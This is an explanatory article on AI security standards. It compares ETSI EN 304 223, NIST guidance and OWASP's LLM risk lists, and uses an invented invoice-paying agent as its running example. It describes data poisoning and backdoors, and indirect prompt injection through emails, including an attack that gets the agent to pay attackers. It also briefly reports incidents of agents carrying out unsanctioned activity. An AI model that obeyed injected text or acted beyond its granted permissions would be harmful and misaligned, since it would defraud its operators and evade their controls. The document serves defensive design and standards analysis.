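# Security requirements for AI systems: from protecting the model to limiting what it may do

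## What a security requirement for an AI system can protect

A security requirement for an AI system is a rule that the system's builders or operators must follow to reduce harm from attackers or from the system's own errors. Standards bodies, national cyber security agencies and industry groups write these requirements, which differ in what they protect. A model-centric requirement protects the model's training data, its weights, or its behaviour under hostile inputs. An action-centric requirement limits, checks or records what an AI system does to other systems, whatever its model outputs.

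Early requirements were mostly model-centric. Much of the guidance since 2025 concerns agents, systems in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools without a human directing each step. The requirements in this guidance are mostly action-centric, and many come from older computer security controls designed for human users and conventional programs. How well these controls work on agents depends partly on conditions that held for those users and programs but may not hold for a language model.

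### The parts of a model and the attacks on them

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Developers train the model with an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. The trained model turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or a paragraph. An attacker can target the training data, weights, inputs or outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of these attacks maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), separates those that happen during training from those that happen once the model is in use.

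Data poisoning is the main attack on training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, the altered examples contain a particular pattern, and the model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input. The number of examples needed can be tiny. Vassilev, in 2025 slides for NIST, put it at roughly 0.001 per cent of the data, or one example in 100,000. Getting at the data is not always hard either. NIST points out that a large training set is often a list of links to other people's servers, and usually no single organisation controls all of it.

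Weights are a target for theft because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to prevent this in a report for the research organisation RAND. According to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and defines five levels of security, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the leading AI companies, estimates that their defences are at about level 3, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not stronger attackers. Model extraction is a slower method that needs no break-in. The attacker sends the model many queries and works out information about it from the answers.

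An attacker can change the input a model receives. An adversarial input looks almost the same as an ordinary one to a person but makes the model produce a different output. Researchers have used such inputs to make image classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs. Input attacks on language models usually take the form of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

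A model's outputs can leak information about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's answers to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters a lot if the records all come from one clinic's patients. Model inversion goes further and recovers sensitive information about the training data. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European baseline standard, uses the term "model inversion" and focuses mainly on data, models and inputs. NIST's nearest equivalent term is "data reconstruction".

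Defences exist against all of these attacks, but they lack the guarantees that engineers expect elsewhere in security. Cryptographers can prove, under stated conditions, that an encryption scheme is secure. NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. In practice, a model-centric requirement against prompt injection lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, but nobody can guarantee that it will stop them all.

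### When an output becomes an action

A chatbot's wrong or manipulated output usually causes harm because a person believes it. An agent's output can cause harm without anyone believing it, because software acts on it directly. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model's output specifies a tool (such as a function for sending mail or querying a database) and the values to pass to it. The software calls the tool, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats until the task is finished.

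Because of this loop, the output takes effect on other systems before anyone has read it, and whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next input. A stranger who writes a web page or an email may therefore be writing part of the agent's prompt. NIST's examples of the result include agents that run an attacker's code or send out private data. Researchers have also described an attack that spreads like a computer worm, in which a malicious email instructs a model inside a mail program to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six national agencies on what agents may do, likewise distinguishes agentic from generative AI by its ability to act without human intervention.

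NIST's 2025 catalogue is almost entirely about models. It gives agents only two paragraphs of their own and describes security research on them as being at an early stage. But its advice on indirect prompt injection includes action-centric measures. Because current defences are incomplete, NIST suggests that designers may assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material and build accordingly, for instance by using several models with different permissions or a narrow interface between the model and the untrusted source.

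One way to tell the two kinds of requirement apart is to ask whether they would still hold if an attacker dictated every word the model outputs. An action-centric requirement should, but a model-centric requirement would already have failed, because its purpose was to prevent such control.

### The older controls and what they need from a principal

Most action-centric requirements descend from four ideas that predate language models, all of which govern principals. A principal is any identity to which an organisation grants permissions and attributes actions: a person, a service or an agent. The concept comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on shared computers. They treated the principal as the unit of accountability, and in the simplest case it stood for one human user. They also saw reasons to give one user a second principal.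 For example, a user responsible for valuable data could do unrelated work under a principal without access to that data, so that a mistake could not damage it.

Two of the eight design principles in the tutorial concern permissions directly. Under least privilege, every program and every user operates with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit after a misuse. The principle does not limit harm done with a permission that the job needs. It also works only if somebody can specify the job beforehand, which is easy for a payroll program but harder for an agent that receives an open-ended goal and picks its own steps. It is tempting to grant such an agent every permission it might need.

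Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For agents, identifying the source is the difficult part, because the agent's software sends a payment request but the idea of making it may have come from an email.

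Segregation of duties comes from bookkeeping. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of computer security was about disclosure and was modeled on protecting classified information, whereas businesses worry first about the integrity of their data. They based their policy on commercial data processing practice, where the rule is that no principal can complete a sensitive transaction alone. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar principle, separation of privilege, which they credited to Roger Needham and illustrated with the two keys of a bank's safe-deposit box. Once different parties hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. This depends on the parties being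 independent, because a second key adds little if they collude or if the same lie convinces both of them.

The confused deputy is a type of failure that explains how an attack can succeed even when all the controls above are in place. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write files in its system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which he was not authorized to change. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

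The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler extra permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, which it had no way to keep apart. Limiting that permission to the statistics file would not have fixed this, because a user could still have named that file for the debugging output. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler holds its own for the statistics file, and neither can be used in place of the other. This requires the program's author to know, at each line that writes something, on whose behalf it is writing. A language model has no such lines, because it takes in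 its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text.

Zero trust is the most recent of the four. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in August 2020, addressed a weakness in corporate networks that checked people at the edge and then trusted them inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. Under zero trust, no request is trusted just because of where it comes from. A policy decision point, a component separate from the requester, allows or refuses access under a written policy, and a policy enforcement point in the path to the resource carries out the decision. The policy can depend on the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time and place, and how far the behaviour departs from its usual pattern. Permission to use one resource does not extend to another.

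NIST included applications and other non-human requesters in zero trust from the start, so it needs less adaptation than the other controls to cover an agent. It is less strict in one respect than its slogan suggests, since the requester may have been checked only "sometime recently" and not directly before each transaction. A larger limitation is that zero trust can catch only problems that its policy checks for, such as a stolen identity, an unpatched machine or odd behaviour. An agent passes all of these checks if it has valid credentials, runs on a healthy server and makes a payment much like yesterday's, even when an attacker's email prompted the payment.

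### An invented invoice agent

The following example is invented. A company runs an agent that reads emails from suppliers, looks up the matching contracts, and pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros each, with at most 40 payments a day. The company could write these model-centric requirements for it:

- The developer records where every training example came from and screens the examples for signs of poisoning.
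- Only named staff can reach the weights, and nobody can copy them off the company's servers.
- Before each release, testers send the model altered invoices and emails with hidden instructions, and they count how often it obeys.
- A filter scans incoming mail for text that reads like a command to the model.
- Testers confirm that outsiders cannot extract suppliers' bank details from the model's answers.

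The action-centric requirements would look quite different:

- The payment tool refuses any invoice above 5,000 euros and any payment after the fortieth of the day.
- The agent can read the contracts of suppliers with an open invoice, and it cannot edit any contract (least privilege).
- The payment tool accepts a contract reference and never an account number, and it takes the account from the contract record (Hardy's remedy, more or less).
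- A policy decision point checks each payment against the contract and the delivery record at the moment of payment (complete mediation and zero trust).
- An employee, not the agent, approves any change to a supplier's bank account (segregation of duties).
- The company logs every tool call in a place where the agent cannot write.

The two payment limits cap the agent's payments at 200,000 euros a day, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. This cap holds only because the payment tool enforces the limits. If the company instead writes "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the model's instructions, the requirement becomes model-centric, and a successful prompt injection overrides it. The limits also don't protect against an email that asks for 4,900 euros to be sent to a new account, because the agent is allowed to pay that amount. The contract reference stops that payment, as long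 as the contract record is correct.

The move from the first list towards the second can be followed through a small number of documents and designs:

- OWASP's lists of the main security risks in AI applications, 2023 to 2026
- CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from steering an agent's plan, 2025
- the Rule of Two, Meta's limit on which powers an agent may combine, 2025
- ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard, adopted on 8 December 2025
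- the six agencies' joint guidance on agentic AI
- NIST's work on the identity of agents, which builds on its zero trust publication of 2020

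## The European baseline standard of 2025 and its focus on data, models and inputs

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Because it is a European Standard (EN), national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The 16-page document applies to AI systems meant for deployment, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build and test purely for research.

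ETSI groups the standard's 13 principles by five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, so 5.1.2-6 is provision 6 under Principle 2. Most principles also name the parties responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. A company that builds an agent and then runs it is both developer and operator. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

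### From the 2023 guidelines to a European Standard

The standard derives from guidelines for secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. The guidelines took their approach from general software security and emphasized how a company is run. For example, suppliers were to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, and leaders were to make security a business priority.

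In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partners followed with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. When New Zealand's NCSC (2024) announced that guidance, it warned that attackers may try to co-opt deployed AI systems and use them maliciously. This is close to the problem with agents, since the harm falls on someone other than the system's owner. ETSI lists the 2023 guidelines in its references but not the 2024 document, so any influence from the 2024 document was probably indirect.

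The UK government turned the 2023 guidelines into a voluntary code. According to the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 19 international partners had endorsed the guidelines. The department consulted on its plan between May and August 2024, and 80 per cent of respondents supported it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. The NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, list the main changes in the updated code, including a new principle on disposing of AI systems. Disposal is now also the last topic in the European standard.

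The department also commissioned a guide to the code from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect and a co-chair at OWASP, the application security group. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* stated that the code would become the basis of an ETSI specification, TS 104 223, which ETSI published in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that the specification had 13 core principles and 72 "trackable principles", the same numbers as in the later standard. The trade association techUK describes the same origin in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code".

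The European baseline standard was adopted at the end of 2025 but is based on drafting from 2023 and 2024, before most of the guidance on agents existed. This probably explains much of its emphasis on data, models and inputs.

### What the 72 provisions protect

ETSI defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans define. Actions appear in a note to the definition of "prediction", as one of several further outputs that may follow a prediction. The word "agent" does not appear. Autonomous systems are mentioned once, as an example of the technologies that count as "affected entities".

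The standard's treatment of threats has a similar focus. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems, and recommends that they address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, all of which concern training data. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but no provision mentions it. The closest is provision 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures.

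A count of the provisions shows the balance better than a few examples. Each provision counts once, under the part of the system that its wording protects or controls. If it names several parts, it counts under the first, unless the reason it gives concerns another part. A separate class covers provisions on staff training, communication, or the assessment, testing and documentation of a system as a whole, along with the few that cover all of an organisation's assets together.

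| What the provision protects or controls | Count | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and other data | 10 | 5.1.2-5, 5.1.4-4, 5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.2-3, 5.2.4-2, 5.2.4-2.1, 5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2 |
| The model, its configuration and its behaviour | 11 | 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.1, 5.2.3-3, 5.2.4-1.2, 5.2.4-3, 5.2.5-4, 5.2.5-4.1, 5.4.1-3, 5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-3, 5.4.2-4 |
| The model against hostile inputs | 2 | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.2-2 |
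| Infrastructure, suppliers and recovery | 10 | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-3, 5.1.3-4, 5.2.1-3, 5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-5, 5.2.2-6, 5.2.3-1 |
| The system's own actions | 6 | 5.1.2-6, 5.1.3-1.2, 5.1.4-1, 5.1.4-2, 5.1.4-3, 5.4.2-1 |
| The organisation, or the system as a whole | 33 | All the others |

The largest class by far, with 33 provisions, protects no particular part of the system. These provisions would suit an agent about as well as an image classifier, and include duties such as training staff, testing before release and telling end-users about updates. Of the provisions specific to the AI itself, 23 are model-centric (data, model and inputs combined) and 6 are action-centric.

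Some of these placements are debatable. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on "data and inputs" and is classed under data only because that word comes first. A stricter classification would remove 5.1.3-1.2 and 5.1.4-2 from the action class, for reasons given below, leaving four provisions. A broader one would add 5.4.2-2 and 5.4.2-4, on analysing logs and watching for changes in behaviour, for a total of eight. In every case, action-centric provisions are a small part of the standard.

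The provisions are also concentrated in the early phases, with 57 of the 72 in design and development. The deployment phase has five, all about what operators tell end-users and how they support people during an incident. Maintenance has eight and end of life two. The standard adds little after deployment, which is when an agent does its damage, although a design provision can still bind a running system, as 5.1.2-6 does.

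### The provisions that limit, check or record actions

Only provision 5.1.2-6 directly limits what an AI system may do in other systems. Where an AI system will interact with other systems or data sources, developers and operators shall ensure that it gets permissions on them only "as required for functionality" and that the risk has been assessed. The requirement is action-centric because the other system enforces the permissions regardless of what the model outputs.

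The provision resembles least privilege but is looser. It limits permissions to those the whole system needs to function, whereas least privilege limits them to those the current task needs. An agent that will need every supplier's contract at some point in the year may therefore have access to all of them every day. The provision also sets no time limit, so nobody has to withdraw a permission when a task is finished. It covers which permissions the system has, but not how often the system uses them or at whose prompting.

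Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to manage the risks of models that can do more than the system needs, where the extra functionality adds risk. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of media in a system that uses only one, such as a model that accepts images when the system only needs text. Because this example concerns the model's capabilities, a stricter reader would class the provision as model-centric. For an agent, the natural application would be a mail tool that can delete messages when the job is only to read them. Developers might manage the risk without removing the extra function.

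Three provisions under Principle 4 cover human oversight. Developers or operators should build in capabilities for it (5.1.4-1), and developers should make outputs easy for the responsible humans to assess, for example by making them explainable (5.1.4-2). Where a company relies on oversight as a risk control, it shall also maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight (5.1.4-3). None of these provisions specifies which decisions need a human or whether the human has to decide before the system acts. The timing hardly matters for a system that produces a report, which the reader can reject, but it is crucial for an agent, because a person who reviews a payment the next morning can no longer prevent it.

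ETSI also requires operators to log "system and user actions" to support compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (5.4.2-1). This is the only provision that describes the system itself as acting. ETSI recommends but does not require that operators read the logs to check that models still produce the desired outputs and to detect anomalies, breaches or unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2). It does not require that the logged system be unable to alter the log, or that entries show on whose behalf the system acted.

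The phrase "least privilege" occurs once in the standard, in 5.2.2-3, which requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege. ETSI's stated reason is that training data not based on public sources shall be present only in those environments. The principle thus restricts the people and programs that build the model, chiefly to prevent data leaks. The rule is sensible, but it would not limit the access an operator gives a finished agent.

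The standard has two smaller gaps of the same kind. ETSI defines guardrails as predefined constraints that limit a system's outputs and behaviours, which seems broad enough to cover a payment limit. But only one provision mentions guardrails, and it recommends that developers document them (5.2.4-1.1). The other gap is that a company decommissioning a system shall securely delete the applicable data and configuration details (5.5.1-2), with no mention of the accounts and permissions the system holds elsewhere. For a retired agent, these may be more dangerous than leftover data or configuration details.

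### Whether the baseline already covers agents

NCSC regards agents as already within the standard. In its blog post *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (15 May 2026), it describes EN 304 223 as containing baseline requirements for "AI systems writ large, including agentic systems". The post summarises joint guidance that NCSC wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. The quotation comes from what appears to be the full text of the post on the website New Business.

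This is correct as a statement about scope. An agent generates decisions for objectives that humans define, so it meets ETSI's definition, and nothing in the standard exempts it. Several general provisions also apply naturally to agents. The company has to revisit its threat modelling whenever it introduces a new setting or configuration option (5.1.3-1.1), and connecting an agent to another tool would surely count. A tool from an outside supplier is an external component that needs its own risk assessment (5.1.2-4). The company also needs a plan for managing incidents (5.2.2-5).

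One can reasonably argue that a baseline should stop there. ETSI describes its provisions as high-level and leaves implementation examples to a separate guide, TR 104 128. A short standard that lists no particular controls for agents will go out of date more slowly than one that does. A careful operator could use the required threat analysis to notice that an email can steer the agent, and then work out most of the controls that later guidance spells out.

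A less careful operator can also comply. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators apply controls to the risks they have identified, considering factors such as cost and their own tolerance for risk. Suppose two companies run the same agent, and one caps the agent's payments while the other sets no cap because it would be a nuisance. If both have assessed the risk and recorded their reasoning, it is hard to identify a provision that the second has broken. An assessor would have no reason to look for a cap either, because conformance is judged against the provisions, and they do not require one. ETSI covers the evaluation of systems in a further document, TS 104 216.

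NCSC's own advice shows how much it had to add. The blog post gives eight practical steps for agents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* presented them as best practices that EN 304 223 defines. Set beside the text of the standard, the steps fall into three groups:

- Managing dependencies, monitoring behaviour, threat modelling and planning for incidents all have clear counterparts, although much of the monitoring is only recommended.
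- Least privilege, limits on scope and secure defaults have partial ones. Provision 5.1.2-6 covers the minimum access an agent needs but omits NCSC's "for the shortest time required", and nothing restricts which actions an agent can take or when it can take them.
- Temporary credentials, which expire by themselves so that a stolen or forgotten one soon becomes useless, have no counterpart at all.

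Most of the missing or incomplete steps are ones that constrain an agent while it works, whereas those that carry over fully would appear in a security plan for almost any software.

NCSC went further three months later, publishing interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It urged organisations to use human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment to contain its mistakes. EN 304 223 requires isolation only for development environments. NCSC added that it was preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice. Its hurry to publish suggests that it did not think operators could tell from the existing provisions what to do, although an agency can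 also add detail to a baseline it considers sound.

The guidelines for public bodies from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), draw mainly on EN 304 223. The companion document, *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), describes agents as "an emerging and specific area of risk" because they operate with elevated credentials and can act at scale. It advises organisations exploring agents to give that risk priority.

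On balance, NCSC is right that EN 304 223 applies to agents, but the standard's only guidance on what an agent may do is a single sentence about permissions and an instruction to assess the risk.

### The invoice agent under the standard

The table compares the company's eleven requirements for the invented invoice agent with EN 304 223, assuming the company is both developer and operator. The first five requirements are model-centric and the other six are action-centric.

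| The company's requirement | Position under EN 304 223 |
|---|---|
| Record and screen the training examples | Required: records for public data (5.2.4-2), checks on data generally (5.2.1-4.1) |
| Restrict access to the weights | Required in general terms, as "proportionate protections" for confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2) |
| Test with altered invoices and hidden instructions | Security testing required (5.2.5-1), choice of attacks left open |
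| Filter incoming mail for commands | Arguable: 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on inputs "when designing the model" |
| Confirm that answers do not leak bank details | Recommended, and only for details in the training data (5.2.5-4) |
| Cap each payment and the number of payments a day | Cap on each payment arguable (5.1.2-6), daily cap not required |
| Read only contracts with an open invoice, edit none | Ban on editing required (5.1.2-6), narrower reading access not |
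| Take the account number from the contract record | Not required |
| Check every payment against a policy | Not required |
| Have an employee approve changes of account | Not required, though 5.1.4-1 recommends a capability for oversight |
| Log every tool call where the agent cannot write | Log required (5.4.2-1), its location left open |

The ETSI standard covers the model-centric requirements fairly well. Even where it leaves the details open, the company could trace each requirement to a provision. Of the action-centric requirements, the standard clearly supports the ban on editing contracts and the existence of a log. The company would have to think of the rest itself.

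Provision 5.2.2-2 of the ETSI standard suggests rate limits for developers who offer outside customers an interface to a model, so that an attacker cannot send enough queries to reverse engineer the model or poison it rapidly. These limits apply to traffic coming into the model, and the standard has no equivalent, such as a daily cap, for calls from the model to a payment system.

Suppose that the company follows every provision and adds nothing. It caps each payment at 5,000 euros, which it takes to be all the agent's function requires, and its payment tool accepts any account number the agent supplies. An attacker sends an email requesting 4,900 euros to a new account. The company has tested the model against hidden instructions, so most such emails fail, but this one works. The log records the payment accurately, and an employee may come across it later. If a hundred such emails succeed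 in one day, the company loses 490,000 euros. The cap of 40 payments a day would have limited the loss to 196,000 euros, and taking account numbers only from the contract record would have prevented it.

Whether the company complied depends on how one reads provision 5.1.2-2, which required it to ensure that the system was designed to withstand adversarial attacks. On a literal reading, the agent failed, as would any agent built on a language model, because nobody can guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection. ETSI seems to accept this in 5.1.3-4, where it warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The more workable reading is that the company must make a reasonable effort to harden the model. On that reading, it complied with the standard even though it lost the money.

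## How the OWASP risk lists moved towards agents' actions, 2023 to 2026

The risk lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) show how thinking about AI security changed from 2023 to 2026, because the same body has revised one list twice for much the same readers. The ETSI standard is a single text based on drafting from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't reflect later changes. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. It published a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in 2023 and a second edition, labelled 2025, in November 2024. The third edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The lists are voluntary guidance, and each entry describes a risk and recommends measures against it.

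### Three editions of the list for LLM applications

| Rank | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
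| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
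| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, so that a browser or database may run it as code. Unbounded consumption means letting users trigger unlimited computing at the operator's expense. Hidden context is everything an application gives the model but does not show the user, such as instructions and descriptions of tools. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the databases that an application searches for passages related to a question.

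Training data poisoning fell from third place to fourth and then fifth, while its scope grew. The 2025 edition renamed it data and model poisoning, and the 2026 edition added attacks on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

Model theft ranked last on the 2023 list and has no entry of its own on the 2025 list. The 2025 entry on unbounded consumption covers part of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* includes model cloning among that entry's possible harms. That covers model extraction, but stealing the weights in a break-in no longer has an entry, probably because most companies building on language models rent them over the internet and never hold the weights. The change is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous weight theft is to developers who do hold them.

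Insecure plugin design, seventh on the 2023 list, covered tools (then usually called plugins) that accepted whatever the model sent them or failed to check whether the request was authorised. It too disappeared in 2025. Some of its subject matter moved to excessive agency, whose 2025 triggers include a compromised "extension", another word for a tool. The earlier entry covered whether a tool's code was sound, while excessive agency also covers whether the application should have the tool at all.

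Excessive agency is OWASP's name for the risk that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It rose from eighth place to sixth and then third.

These moves suggest a shift from protecting models to limiting actions, but the number of entries focused on actions fell from three in 2023 (insecure output handling, insecure plugin design and excessive agency) to two in 2026. Improper output handling also dropped from second place to last. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, warned against reading that drop as good news, because it happened when other entries became more urgent. Even so, the headline of Constantin (2026), *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, is based largely on the rise of one entry.

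The measures that OWASP recommends under the other entries are better evidence for the shift. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the blogger Eric (2026) reviewed the measures for all ten entries and found that those for six rely on least privilege, authorisation outside the model, or checks at the point where software uses an output. The six include prompt injection, for which OWASP recommends least privilege and human approval of high-risk actions. Under hidden context exposure, according to SC Media, OWASP advises developers not to rely on hidden context alone to enforce a policy. A developer following this advice would not enforce the invoice agent's 5,000-euro limit only through the model's instructions.

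A summary of the 2023 edition, *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications*, already includes privilege controls among the defences against prompt injection, but by 2026 more depended on such measures. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that in 2023 the community compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent, and Wilson now regards prompt injection as unavoidable. The 2026 edition therefore advises developers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled and to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when it is fooled.

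### The three causes of excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the risk as damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The cause may be an attacker's email or an ordinary mistake by a weak model. OWASP traces the risk to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The invented invoice agent illustrates how these differ.

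Suppose the company gives the agent a general banking tool that can make payments, set up standing orders and add payees. The agent only needs to make payments, so the other two functions are excessive. An attacker's email could get the agent to set up a standing order, which a limit on single payments may not catch. The remedy is a tool that can only pay invoices.

A tool has excessive permissions when its account on the system behind it can do more than the tool needs. The agent's contract tool may offer only a reading function but log in to the database with an account that can also edit. This becomes dangerous when another tool uses the same login or the agent runs its own code. Injected text can then make the agent change the account number in a supplier's contract. The payment tool takes the number from that record, which is a sound control in itself, but the excess permission defeats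 it and the tool pays the attacker.

An agent can have too much autonomy even when its functions and permissions are right. An agent that processes changes to suppliers' bank details must be able to edit them, but it could do so as soon as it receives an email requesting a change. The remedy is to hold each change until an employee has phoned the supplier.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends minimising the number of tools, what each can do and what permissions it has. Wilson's list, which Constantin summarises, goes further, and each item on it is based on an older control. Read-only tools apply least privilege. Making requests under the user's own limited identity addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on someone else's behalf. A policy enforcement point between the model and other systems comes from zero trust, and human approval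 of actions that are hard to reverse is a form of segregation of duties. The advice about identity is the hardest to apply to the invoice agent, because it works from suppliers' emails and has no user whose identity it could use.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the whole approach. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour anew on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that restrictions prevent an agent from finding and repairing its own security gaps. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. This is reasonable advice for actions that someone can undo, but much weaker for payments, since the money may be gone before anyone detects the failure. Nor does a limit require anyone to foresee the agent's behaviour, because the payment tool can refuse 6,000 euros whatever steps led to the request.

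### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

The first two editions ranked risks by practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 records (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

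The September press release from OWASP (2026) mentions "thousands" of incidents but gives neither the exact count nor the weights. The precise figures come from Wilson and from accounts of the document, including Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). These sources agree, but all draw on the project itself, so none is an independent check on its sorting.

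The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. They considered a quarter weight for the data enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence were far apart. Misinformation, the clearest case, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti suggests that voters may still think of a wrong answer as something a person reads, when it can now trigger a tool call. Excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record.

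Prompt injection's first place is harder to explain. Practitioners voted it first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks with these weights, prompt injection would have scored at best 3.5 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Sensitive information disclosure, which also ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, would have scored about 2 and come first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks. It may have used vote shares, which would let a large lead among voters outweigh a low position in the incident record.

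### Why prompt injection comes first with few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. This is plausible, because strong defenses can keep incidents rare even when the threat is serious, as vaults do for bank robberies.

A low count could have other explanations, though. Attackers may have had easier methods, and companies may not notice or report injections. Public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products with many customers, so an attack on an agent that a company built for itself may never appear there. The count also depends on how incidents are classified, because an email that tricks an agent into leaking a customer file could count as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.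 The count alone is not enough to tell whether defences kept it low. Comparing similar companies with strong and weak defences would be more informative, since the weakly defended ones should have many more incidents if OWASP is right.

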